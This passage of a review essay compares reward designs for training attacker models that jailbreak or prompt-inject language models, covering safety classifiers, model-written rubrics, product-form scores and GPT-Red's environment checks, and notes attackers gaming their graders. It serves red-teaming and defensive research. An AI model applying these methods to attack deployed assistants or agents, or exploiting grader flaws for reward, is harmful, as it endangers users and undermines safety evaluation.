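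A separate test does isolate the effect of training. Without the selection algorithm, training raised the success rate of a single attempt against Llama 3.1 8B from 38.5% to 55.8%, or from 40 to 58 of 104 requests. However, this test counted any response without refusal words as a success. The researchers left out GPT-4o's grades because they believed it often mistook successful attacks for failures. But in the example they print, the target offers a plan for researching car theft and its prevention without explaining how to steal a car, so GPT-4o's verdict of "safe" looks right.

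### Success and variety in the first experiments

Perez and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, the language model behind the chatbot, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into saying offensive things. The classifier scored each reply in the context of the conversation and reached 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 87.5. An earlier classifier for the same data had almost the same accuracy, 85.1%, but a lower F1 of 80.8.

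The attacker was the full-size Gopher, writing questions that might open a conversation. The researchers compared four ways of producing them:

- Zero-shot generation samples questions from the untrained attacker, given a one-line instruction. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies.
- Few-shot generation adds earlier questions to the instruction as examples, with a preference for the successful ones.
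- Supervised learning fine-tunes the attacker on the successful questions.
- Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised attacker and raises the reward −log(1 − p), less a KL penalty. Text without a question mark earns a fixed −3.

The table compares these with questions that paid human adversaries wrote. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are unique, so a higher figure means more variety.

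| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

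With the strongest penalty, the trained attacker did slightly better than people and wrote somewhat less varied questions. Weakening the penalty tripled its success rate, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". A string check would allow the same repetition because, like the classifier, it gives a successful question the same reward whether the attacker has asked it once or a thousand times.

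The 42.3% figure is hard to interpret because the classifier that counted the offensive replies also supplied the reward. Perez and colleagues found one of the classifier's errors by running it on the attacker's questions, an error nobody could have found by reading its weights. It flagged 3.5 times as many questions as chatbot replies. In the training conversations the human adversary always spoke first, so odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned to use a remark's position to predict whether it was offensive. Putting "Hello" in front of each question moved the question to an even-numbered turn, and the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

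They advised adapting to the classifier's likely errors. If it raises many false alarms, it should only produce a shortlist for people or other classifiers to check. If it misses too much, lowering the threshold will catch more but also raise more false alarms. For phone numbers, e-mail addresses and other contact details, they searched the replies with regular expressions instead of a learned classifier.

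### Training a classifier for the case at hand

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object to starting with a ready-made classifier. If a program can already recognise the failures, the developer could use it to filter the training data or the responses, and red-teaming would add little. A ready-made classifier also reflects somebody else's idea of failure. They propose sampling the target's ordinary output, having people label it, and training a classifier on those labels before training the attacker.

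The researchers first tried this with toxic text from GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. An existing toxicity classifier labelled 80,000 sentences in place of human labellers, and the researchers trained five new classifiers on those labels. The attacker's reward came from the new classifiers, plus a bonus for varied attacks. The existing classifier labelled under 1% of the original sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of the responses to the trained attackers. Because it did not supply the reward directly, this is better evidence than scoring an attacker with the same classifier that rewarded it, although the new classifiers may have inherited some of the existing classifier's errors.

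In the main experiment, the team looked for false statements by a version of GPT-3. Contractors labelled 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The third label covers opinions, obscure facts, vague remarks and ungrammatical text, and the team added it only after seeing how many statements fitted neither of the other two. Each statement received two labels, which matched for 60.5% of statements and directly contradicted each other for 11.7%. When the labels were combined, 60% of the statements counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

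For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims marked true or false, and a third on labels that ChatGPT gave to the same 20,000 statements. They then trained attackers against each set. In the table, each classifier is used to classify the attacks made against it, and its accuracy is measured on its own validation data.

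| Source of labels | Accuracy on false statements | Judged false before training | Judged false after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelling the target's output | 44% | 30% | 74% |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% |
| ChatGPT labelling the target's output | 63% | 17% | 76% |

The CREAK classifiers gave the highest success rate, but the responses showed no apparent tendency to be false. They were mostly toxic descriptions of violence, with no claim that could be true or false. The attackers trained on ChatGPT's labels elicited similar text or strings of code-like words. The CREAK classifiers could only label text "true" or "false", neither of which suited such text, and the attacker exploited that. ChatGPT could also use the third label, but its labels matched the human labels on only 54% of statements.

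The attackers trained on human labels mainly drew out statements about American politicians and Russia. Casper and colleagues take this as a success, and as a sign that the classifiers had generalised, since the labelled data contained very little politics. The printed examples support a weaker conclusion, because most are broken sentences, and the labelling instructions told contractors to mark ungrammatical text as "neither". The classifiers recognised only 19% of the "neither" statements in the validation data, so these attackers may have been exploiting the same weakness less conspicuously. The comparison shows convincingly that the other two rewards failed, but it includes no human count of how often the reward based on human labels worked.

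Validation accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a reward. The classifiers that Casper and colleagues preferred were the worst of the three at recognising false statements in validation. Validation data resembles the training data, but an attacker soon elicits text unlike either.

### A hate-speech classifier meets a polite refusal

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give the clearest example of a classifier that worked on one generation of targets and failed on the next. Their attacker was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They define its reward as

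R(x) = exp( (1/β) × average of log p(x, y) ) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

where p(x, y) is the classifier's score for attack x and response y, and the average covers five responses to the same attack. The second factor, the probability of the attack under the frozen starting attacker, does much the same work as the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, and trained the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to this reward, a method that belongs with the discussion of variety below.

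For the older targets, GPT-2 and Dolly, Lee and colleagues used scores from a RoBERTa model trained to detect hate speech. For Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, they used Llama Guard. To show why, they trained an attacker against Llama 2 7B Chat with the RoBERTa classifier as the reward, then rescored the results with Llama Guard.

Lee and colleagues print four of the attacks. Three are requests for ways to hurt an invented group or person, and the fourth is a request for Nazi content. Llama 2 refused all four. The RoBERTa classifier scored them at 0.90, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.72, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01. In the reward formula, a score of 0.90 leaves the logarithm of the first factor only 1.05 below its maximum, while a score of 0.01 leaves it 46 below. The attacker therefore received nearly the full reward for refusals.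 Lee and colleagues report that two other reinforcement-learning methods had the same problem on Llama 2 and Gemma.

They describe this as reward hacking and don't diagnose it further, but the refusals suggest an explanation. GPT-2 continues the text it is given, so a hateful opening tends to get a hateful continuation, and a classifier that reacts to hostile language will usually be right. Llama 2's refusals name what it won't do. They repeat the name of the group and mention harming, poisoning or exterminating it, so a harmless response contains much of the vocabulary of hate speech. The classifier's input also included the attack itself, and its hostile wording may have been enough to produce a high score. Scoring the responses alone would show which explanation matters more. In either case, the classifier had learned to recognise hateful text, but it now needed to judge whether the target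 went along with the attack.

The responses in the four examples are plainly refusals, so the error did occur, but the examples don't show how often, and the paper gives no overall rate.

With Llama Guard as the reward, 85.2% of the attacks on Gemma 2B succeeded. When Lee and colleagues sent 1,024 of them to ten other open models, between 22.9% and 77.2% succeeded. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks developed against Llama 2 7B succeeded against GPT-4o. But using the better classifier was not enough to produce a useful attacker. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, reached 98.5% on Gemma 2B by writing almost the same attack every time. Its attacks had a 90.8% success rate on Mistral 7B and 0% on the other nine models. Llama Guard also graded the attacks on the safety-trained targets, so any that exploited its weaknesses would count as successes.

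Lee and colleagues concede that an operator could stop such attacks by filtering responses with the classifier used to train the attacker, a point similar to Casper and colleagues' objection. But a filter doesn't make the target itself less likely to produce harmful responses, whereas fine-tuning on the attacks can help. Gemma 2B fine-tuned on refusals to these attacks resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods better than versions fine-tuned on those methods' own attacks did. This fine-tuning barely changed its performance on six general benchmarks.

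### The accuracy of current classifiers

Classifiers have improved since the hate-speech model, and the best can agree with human ratings almost as closely as a rubric does, as HarmBench's did in Souly and colleagues' comparison. But their quality varies widely. *RealGuard* (2026), which proposes a new safeguard, reports how well several existing safeguards identify harmful responses. The table gives F1 scores for three of the paper's five benchmarks and an average over all five, weighted by benchmark size.

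| Classifier | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.9 | 70.7 | 90.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 43.7 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 64.1 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, strict) | 66.7 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 70.5 | 80.4 | 86.9 | 81.4 |

Larger or newer classifiers aren't necessarily better. Llama Guard 4 does slightly worse than its smaller predecessor, Llama Guard 3, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters outperforms both. Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 53.6%, so as a reward function it would give no reward for almost half of the harmful responses. Roblox Guard has a recall of 86.3%. These results are from fixed benchmarks, and none of the responses came from an attacker trained against the classifier.

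An F1 score also does not show whether a classifier's errors are mostly false alarms or missed detections. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, had to choose judges for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which teams attacked and defended coding assistants. The judges' scores were used to choose attacks, not to train an attacker, but false alarms would distort either process. The team had about 1,450 labelled conversations for detecting malicious code and set aside a random tenth for testing. The paper does not report the false-alarm rates below, which are approximations calculated from its other figures.

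| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.625 | 0.988 | 0.765 | about 88% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.750 | 0.941 | 0.835 | about 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.810 | about 15% |

The prompted judge, a large general model given written guidelines but no training for the task, classified nearly everything as malicious. The fine-tuned Llama model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on suitable labels, was far better at telling malicious code from harmless code, although the judge was almost nine times its size. CodeBERT, a small model already trained on source code, had the best F1, but Horal and colleagues chose the Llama model for its precision, accepting that it would miss a quarter of the malicious code. The test set had only about 145 conversations, from the same contest as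 the training data, so small differences mean little, but the gap in false alarms is large.

The main difficulty with this approach is getting enough labelled examples. Horal and colleagues also needed a judge for malicious explanations, such as advice on carrying out a cyberattack, but only 181 of their 1,605 labelled examples were malicious. They considered that too few for fine-tuning and compared prompted models instead. On a balanced test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.860 but found only 27.1% of the malicious explanations. Llama 3.3 70B, which had flagged almost everything in the code test, found 66.9% with a precision of 0.846, and the team used it in the contest.

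## The case for goal-specific rubrics and combined rewards

A rubric reward avoids the shortage of labelled data that limited Horal and colleagues, because a new goal needs one written question instead of hundreds of labelled conversations. The question also makes the reward specific to the goal, so a rubric can accept a correct response in any wording and reject a harmful response to some other request.

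However, an attacker may train on thousands of goals, and each needs its own question. Beutel and colleagues showed in December 2024 that a language model can write both the goals and the questions. Their target, GPT-4 Turbo, is long out of date, but later projects still use the idea. For instance, Padmakumar and colleagues also have a model write a rubric for each goal.

### Goals and criteria written by a model

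Beutel and colleagues produced goals in two ways. For prompt injections, they showed a model a few examples and asked for 200 more. Each example paired a goal, such as persuading the user to exercise daily, with a criterion, "urges daily exercise". For jailbreaks, they took conversations that Anthropic had published in 2022, in which people tried to provoke unsafe responses, and had a model write a goal and a criterion for each one. They told the model to make each criterion specific to what made the request unsafe. "Explains in detail how to embezzle money" was better than "explains how to commit a crime", which would also reward advice on burglary. The words "in detail" exclude responses that agree to help but give no real content, which a list of refusal phrases would fail to catch.

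The goal goes into the attacker's instructions, together with a plain example attack that is usually too blunt to work. The criterion becomes a yes-or-no question about the target's response, and the reward is the probability that the grading model assigns to "yes":

R_rubric = P(yes | response, criterion)

Beutel and colleagues call this a rule-based reward, but the rule is a sentence that a language model has to interpret. For prompt injections it was the only measure of success. For jailbreaks they also wanted the response to violate a general safety policy, so they averaged the rubric with OpenAI's Moderation API, a learned safety classifier:

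R_success = 0.5 × R_rubric + 0.5 × R_moderation

### Similarity, diversity and length

Success was one of four terms in the full reward:

R = R_success × R_similarity × R_diversity × R_length

The similarity term compares the attack with the example attack in the attacker's instructions. It passes the cosine similarity of their embeddings through an S-shaped function centred on 0.75, so a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.18, 0.75 gives 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.82. The examples differ widely between goals, so an attacker that stays near them can't use the same attack for every goal.

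The diversity term applies when the attacker writes several attacks in a row for one goal, learning after each whether it worked. The term is 1 minus the new attack's highest similarity to any earlier attack, rescaled within each training batch. In one version, the program first removes from each attack's embedding the part that the goals account for, so that only a change of style or tactics counts, not a change of subject. The length term discourages the attacker from padding its attacks with arbitrary text to make them look different. It falls from 1 to 0.5 as the attack's length increases from a lower limit to an upper limit.

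Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the terms worked best, because a high reward then required a good score on every term. Suppose an attack scores 0.9 for success, 0.8 for similarity and 1 for length, and the diversity term is not used. The product is 0.72. If the attack fails and scores 0.1 for success, the product drops to 0.08, whereas an average would drop only from 0.90 to 0.63, which is still a high reward for a failed attack. But when one term is near zero, the product is near zero whatever the other scores are, which gives the attacker little to learn from. For this reason, the length term never falls below 0.5.

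The four terms multiply, but the success term is itself an average of two scores, and that average caused trouble in the jailbreak experiments.

### Jailbreaks: high success on the wrong test

The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, since that might make them refuse to write attacks. They were trained on 5,000 goals and tested on 654 new ones, with ten attacks for each new goal. An attack counted as successful if the Moderation API scored the response above 0.5 in any category of harm.

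The figures for each trained attacker are averages over three training runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. Higher diversity means the attacks resemble one another less. For the last column, Beutel and colleagues rescored the attacks with each goal's own criterion instead of Moderation.

| Reward used in training | Success by Moderation | Diversity | Style diversity | Success by the goal's criterion |
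|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained attacker) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 | not given |
| Moderation only | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0 |
| Moderation with a curiosity bonus for new attacks | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Rubric, Moderation and similarity, single-step | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The same, multi-step with diversity | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.03 |
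| The same, multi-step with style diversity | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.03 |

When Moderation was the only measure of success, the attacker nearly always succeeded but rarely varied its attack. With the combined reward, the success rate was a few points lower and the attacks were much more varied. If only the best of the ten attacks on each goal counts, both the Moderation-only attacker and the multi-step attackers reached a 100% success rate.

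The success rates in the last column are much lower. The single-step attacker's success rate was 0.89 when judged by Moderation but 0.15 when judged against the goal, so at least 74% of its attacks triggered Moderation without meeting the goal. The multi-step attackers met the goal only 3% of the time. One possible reason is that the similarity term applied only to the first attack in each sequence. Later attacks earned reward for differing from earlier ones, and only the neglected rubric kept them on the subject.

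The rubric did not produce the extra variety either. In a further experiment, with one run per setting, Beutel and colleagues removed one term at a time. Without the similarity term, the attacker performed much like one trained on Moderation alone. The similarity term increased diversity considerably more than the rubric did. The jailbreak results therefore support combining rewards but provide little evidence for this rubric.

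### Why the attacker neglected the rubric

Beutel and colleagues explain that the attacker had difficulty satisfying both tests and often ended up optimizing only for Moderation. Averaging the two scores rewarded this. Suppose one kind of attack reliably makes the target write something offensive but never meets the goal. If it scores 0.9 from Moderation and 0 from the rubric, its reward is 0.45 every time. Another kind aims at the goal and gets 0.9 from both graders when it works, but it works only one time in five and otherwise gets a refusal that scores 0. Its average reward is 0.18, and it would have to work half the time to match the first kind.

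Success on one goal also carries over to the next more easily with Moderation than with the rubrics. Moderation applies the same standard to all 5,000 goals, so an attack that triggers it once will probably do so again with small changes, and training on any goal can strengthen a general tendency to trigger it. Each rubric has a different criterion, so progress on embezzlement may not help at all with the next goal.

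Multiplying the two scores would reverse the ranking: the first kind of attack would score 0 and the second would average 0.16. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative that would change how the attacker learns, but they report no results for it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper on training with several rewards, describe the same problem in other tasks. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. Raising the weight of the hard reward helps only if the increase is very large, and sometimes not even then. They recommend withholding the easy reward until the hard one reaches a threshold t. For jailbreaks, that would mean

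R_moderation counts only if R_rubric ≥ t, otherwise it is 0

In their experiments on mathematics problems, where writing a short answer is easier than writing a correct one, models trained this way did better on the priority objective than models trained with larger weights. Training an attacker has an added difficulty because, until one of its attacks meets the criterion, it can learn only from small differences in P(yes).

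### Prompt injection without a second grader

This problem did not arise for prompt injections, because the rubric was the only success reward and the attacker had no easier test to pursue. No general classifier could have replaced the rubric, because the grader has to know what the attacker was trying to achieve. A link to a particular website or an answer in the style of a pirate may be what one user wants and a sign of a successful attack on another.

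Beutel and colleagues used 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 for testing. The goals included getting the target to add a link or an image, repeat a phrase, answer an unrelated question or adopt a style. In training, the attacker planted its text in web pages the target was browsing. In testing, it planted the text in the results of function calls, which are requests a model makes to outside software. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the single-step attacker 32%, and the multi-step attacker 42%. Rewarding stylistic diversity lowered success to 35% but raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62. The untrained attacker's style diversity was 0.78.

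These results are the paper's best evidence for rubric rewards, because the attacker learned a task that had no classifier and applied what it learned to new goals in a new setting. But the paper measured success with the same rubrics that supplied the training reward, even though a string check could have independently tested many of the goals, such as including a link.

### Making relevance a multiplier

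Later projects design the reward so that the attacker can't score well by abandoning the goal. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write whole conversations and encountered a problem they call intent drift. A conversation that begins with a harmful request can shift to a harmless discussion of the same subject, such as the ethics of hacking. The target never refuses, but the attack has still failed. Their reward therefore multiplies a score for relevance to the original request by the average of the scores for harm and detail.

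Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, use the same form. A language model, GPT-4.1, scores each response from 0 to 10 for relevance (a), harm (c) and detail (d), and the attack reward is

A = a × (c + d) / 200

Dividing by 200 keeps the result between 0 and 1. StrongREJECT has a similar structure but uses a refusal check instead of the relevance score. The plain average would be (a + c + d) / 30. The scores below are invented to show where the two formulas disagree.

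| Response | a | c | d | Product form | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, detailed and on the subject | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful and detailed, but off the subject | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Agrees to help but gives almost nothing | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Partly relevant, partly harmful, some detail | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Detailed and on the subject, but harmless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

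The second row shows the Moderation problem again. An attacker that can make the target produce harmful text on a subject of its own choosing earns two thirds of the maximum reward if the scores are averaged and nothing if they are multiplied.

The formulas also reward different improvements. Under the average, one more point on any scale always adds 1/30, or 0.033. Under the product, one more point of relevance adds (c + d)/200, and one more point of harm or detail adds a/200. For the off-topic response in the second row, a point of relevance adds 0.10 and no other change adds anything, so an attacker producing such responses learns to return to the subject.

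The last row shows a weakness of adding the harm and detail scores. A high score for one can make up for a low score for the other, so a long, accurate and harmless article on the subject earns 0.50. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a response must be relevant and either harmful or detailed to earn a reward. This rule can reward an attacker for getting a careful, safe answer, which is the outcome the target's developers want. Multiplying all three scores, a × c × d / 1000, would give this response 0. It would also cut the reward for the partial success in the fourth row from 0.25 to 0.125, making the reward sparser. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly guard against the problem by ending a conversation early only when the reward exceeds 0.9. With a perfect score for relevance, harm and detail must then total more than 18 out of 20.

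Averages remain common in rubric training generally. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method in which a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met. If relevance is one of three equally weighted criteria, an off-topic response can still earn 0.67 by meeting the other two.

### Several rewards at once

A product of scores gives an untrained attacker little to learn from, because its attacks may all be refused and earn close to 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which scores the attack itself. It multiplies faithfulness to the goal by the sum of the scores for following the assigned strategy and for coherence, so a sensible attempt at the right goal can earn something even if it fails. A third reward, for attackers that reason before they write, scores the reasoning and falls to zero if the attacker decides against doing the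 task.

Simple programmed checks override the judge in a few places. For example, the second reward becomes 0 if the attacker's text contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually mean the attacker has answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack.

The program normalises each reward separately within a group of attacks, using the GDPO method from the NVIDIA paper, then adds the results with a weight of 1 for the attack reward and 0.5 for each of the others. Ordinary GRPO instead adds the rewards first and divides by the spread of the totals. Suppose there are two tests that each give 0 or 1, and two attacks in each group. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, so passing both tests counts for no more than passing one. GDPO makes the advantage twice as large in the second group.

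This restores information that GRPO discards, but it would not by itself have stopped the jailbreak rubric from being neglected. If no attack in the group comes close to meeting the criterion, the rubric scores differ little, and normalisation enlarges those small differences, which may be noise.

### Results from the Microsoft attackers

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained open models of three sizes to attack GPT-4.1, using part of AdvBench as goals. They tested the attackers on a held-out quarter of AdvBench and on 200 behaviours from HarmBench, and used the HarmBench classifier as the grader. The table shows the percentage of goals on which the attack succeeded.

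| Attacker | AdvBench, untrained | AdvBench, trained | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, one message | 15.8 | 72.5 | 29.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, up to five messages | 27.5 | 90.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning, one message | 0.0 | 79.1 | 0.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one message | 23.3 | 79.1 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, up to five messages | 59.1 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 91.0 |

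These figures come from a grader that was not used for the training reward, so the gains are more convincing than those in the prompt-injection experiment. Training also did more than stop the attacker from refusing. Open models that had their refusals removed but were not trained as attackers reached at most 52.5% on AdvBench and 55.0% on HarmBench.

The largest attacker kept most of its effectiveness against three targets it was not trained on, with success rates between 82.0% and 92.5%. On HarmBench, it beat a SEMA attacker built from the same base model by 9 to 10.5 points against all three targets, but SEMA did better against two of them on AdvBench. Both attackers trained on AdvBench goals, so HarmBench is the stricter test. The comparison doesn't show that one way of combining scores is better, because both attackers' rewards use relevance as a multiplier. SEMA writes all its messages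 in advance, while the Microsoft attacker reads each response before it continues.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained the attacker and a Qwen2.5 7B target alternately, ten steps at a time. The target's reward was 1 − A on harmful goals. On harmless requests, it was relevance multiplied by detail, which discourages the target from refusing everything. Training against the 14B attacker cut the attack success rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. A rival method, AdvGame, achieved a lower rate on WildJailbreak, 8.5%. The target answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 99.2%, but its scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

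To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the resulting target, so lower is better. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people have shared online.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
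| Weighted sum instead of GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

The full method has the lowest or tied-lowest average in every column, but with three runs and spreads as wide as 17 points, most of the differences could be chance. The second row concerns how to add separate rewards together. None of the versions replaces the product inside the attack reward with an average, so the argument for multiplying by relevance still depends on the arithmetic and on the failure that Beutel and colleagues observed.

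The product also doesn't encourage variety, because the scores for relevance, harm and detail stay the same however often the attacker repeats itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but it lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the new attacks differed mainly in superficial ways.

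### GPT-Red: a different test for each environment

Wallace and colleagues apply goal-specific tests much more broadly. GPT-Red trained in many simulated environments, including web browsing, e-mail, function calls and programming, each with its own check for success. In some, a program checks whether the target kept a PIN secret, replaced text according to a pattern or put data into a fixed format, as required. In others, the attack succeeds if the target sends private data to an outsider, runs untrusted code or deletes a directory. A language model with a rubric scores only the refusal tests, where the goal is harmful advice and no single event marks success.

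GPT-Red's validity check acts as another multiplier, so the reward amounts to

R = valid × success

where "valid" is 0 or 1. In a typical environment, the attacker may change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and the program may also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the text that it replaces. A mixture of programs and language models enforces these limits.

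The refusal tests have two more filters against reward hacking. The first rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. A rubric would score the response as harmful, even though it would tell the user nothing new. The second rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. Both filters exclude attacks that should not count as successes even when the rubric scores the response correctly.

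Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on tasks outside its training. In scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found more working attacks than either the human competitors or an untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent, the two models did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that customers could message. It achieved all three of its objectives, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This last test is small, but its outcome depended on what the machine did rather than on a grader's opinion.

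The other half of the evidence comes from GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in held-out sets, which included attacks on programming agents, a domain left out of its robustness training. When GPT-Red attacked it in a copy of the competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The grader recorded one success among the human competitors' attacks, but a person checked it and found it was an error. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult family of attacks that GPT-Red had discovered, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%.

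All these results come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, the targets and most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that every evaluation has some ambiguity or errors in its labels or rewards. The results also don't isolate the effect of the reward, because GPT-Red differs from GPT-5.5 in its whole training and no experiment compares goal-specific checks with a general classifier.

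Most of the published results are on prompt injection, and GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, the part that uses rubrics. The paper is therefore stronger evidence for fitting the reward to the goal than for using a language model to calculate the reward, and a defender of fixed rewards could cite several of its environments.

Programmed checks also have loopholes. In one environment, the target's instructions forbade emojis and symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the characters as a violation. The attacker received the reward even though nothing harmful had happened and the rule was at fault. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

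### The rubric is also a fallible model

One objection to rubrics is that they replace one fallible model with another. Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank found 274 cases in which their judge wrongly credited an attack with achieving a goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to fool rubric graders by adding long assessments of their own answers. A red-team attacker has less control because it has to get the target to write the misleading text, but the grader has the same weakness.

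*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, gives a simple model of the problem. That paper treats the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise does not systematically favour any kind of response, so it tends to average out over many updates. A constant bias cancels out within each group. Bias that varies between responses, such as higher scores for long answers, is dangerous because the attacker can raise its reward by triggering it. In this model, reward hacking means that the bias term grows during training while true quality stays level or falls.

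Model-written criteria can also be wrong before any training starts. One example criterion that Beutel and colleagues gave their model was "mentions winning a car", for the goal of making the target say that the user has won one. The refusal "I can't tell you that you've won a car" also mentions winning a car, so a grader applying the criterion literally should answer "yes". "Tells the user that they have won a car" would be a better criterion.

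Defenders of rubrics can argue that this correction is easy, because a person can read the criterion, see the fault and rewrite it, whereas a classifier with the same fault needs new labelled data and more training. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates this correction. Before training begins, one part of the system writes responses that satisfy the rubric but fail at the task. Another part revises the rubric, confirms that the bad response now earns a lower reward, and sends the new version back for further attacks. The method is for rubrics in general, but a refusal that meets the car criterion is the kind of response it looks for.

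Narrow questions may also be harder to exploit than broad ones. A text that happens to trigger a general classifier earns reward on every goal, while a text that wrongly gets a yes to a question about embezzlement is of little use on a question about exercise. Beutel and colleagues report some signs that narrower rubrics reduce reward hacking, though they call the evidence anecdotal and the problem open. However, if one model answers all the questions, a weakness in that model, such as a tendency to accept confident claims of success, can affect its answers across goals.

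Combining graders reduces false positives only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each of two graders wrongly passes 10% of failed attacks. If an attack must pass both and their errors are independent, only 1% of failed attacks get through. If they always err on the same attacks, 10% still do. Requiring both also rejects some real successes, since two independent graders that each pass 90% of them will both pass only 81%. For their attack reward, Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to score responses for relevance, harm and detail, and GPT-4.1 is also the target that writes those responses. It may readily give harmful answers that it wrongly scores as safe, and the attacker would then get little reward for finding them.

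## Does the reward stay accurate when an attacker is trained against it?

Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of responses. Such a set contains plenty of successes, whereas an untrained attacker mostly fails. Suppose the attacker writes 10,000 attacks, of which 1% truly succeed, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly credits 2% of the failures. On a test set with equal numbers of each, this grader would be 94% accurate. In training it rewards

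- 0.90 × 100 = 90 real successes
- 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 false successes

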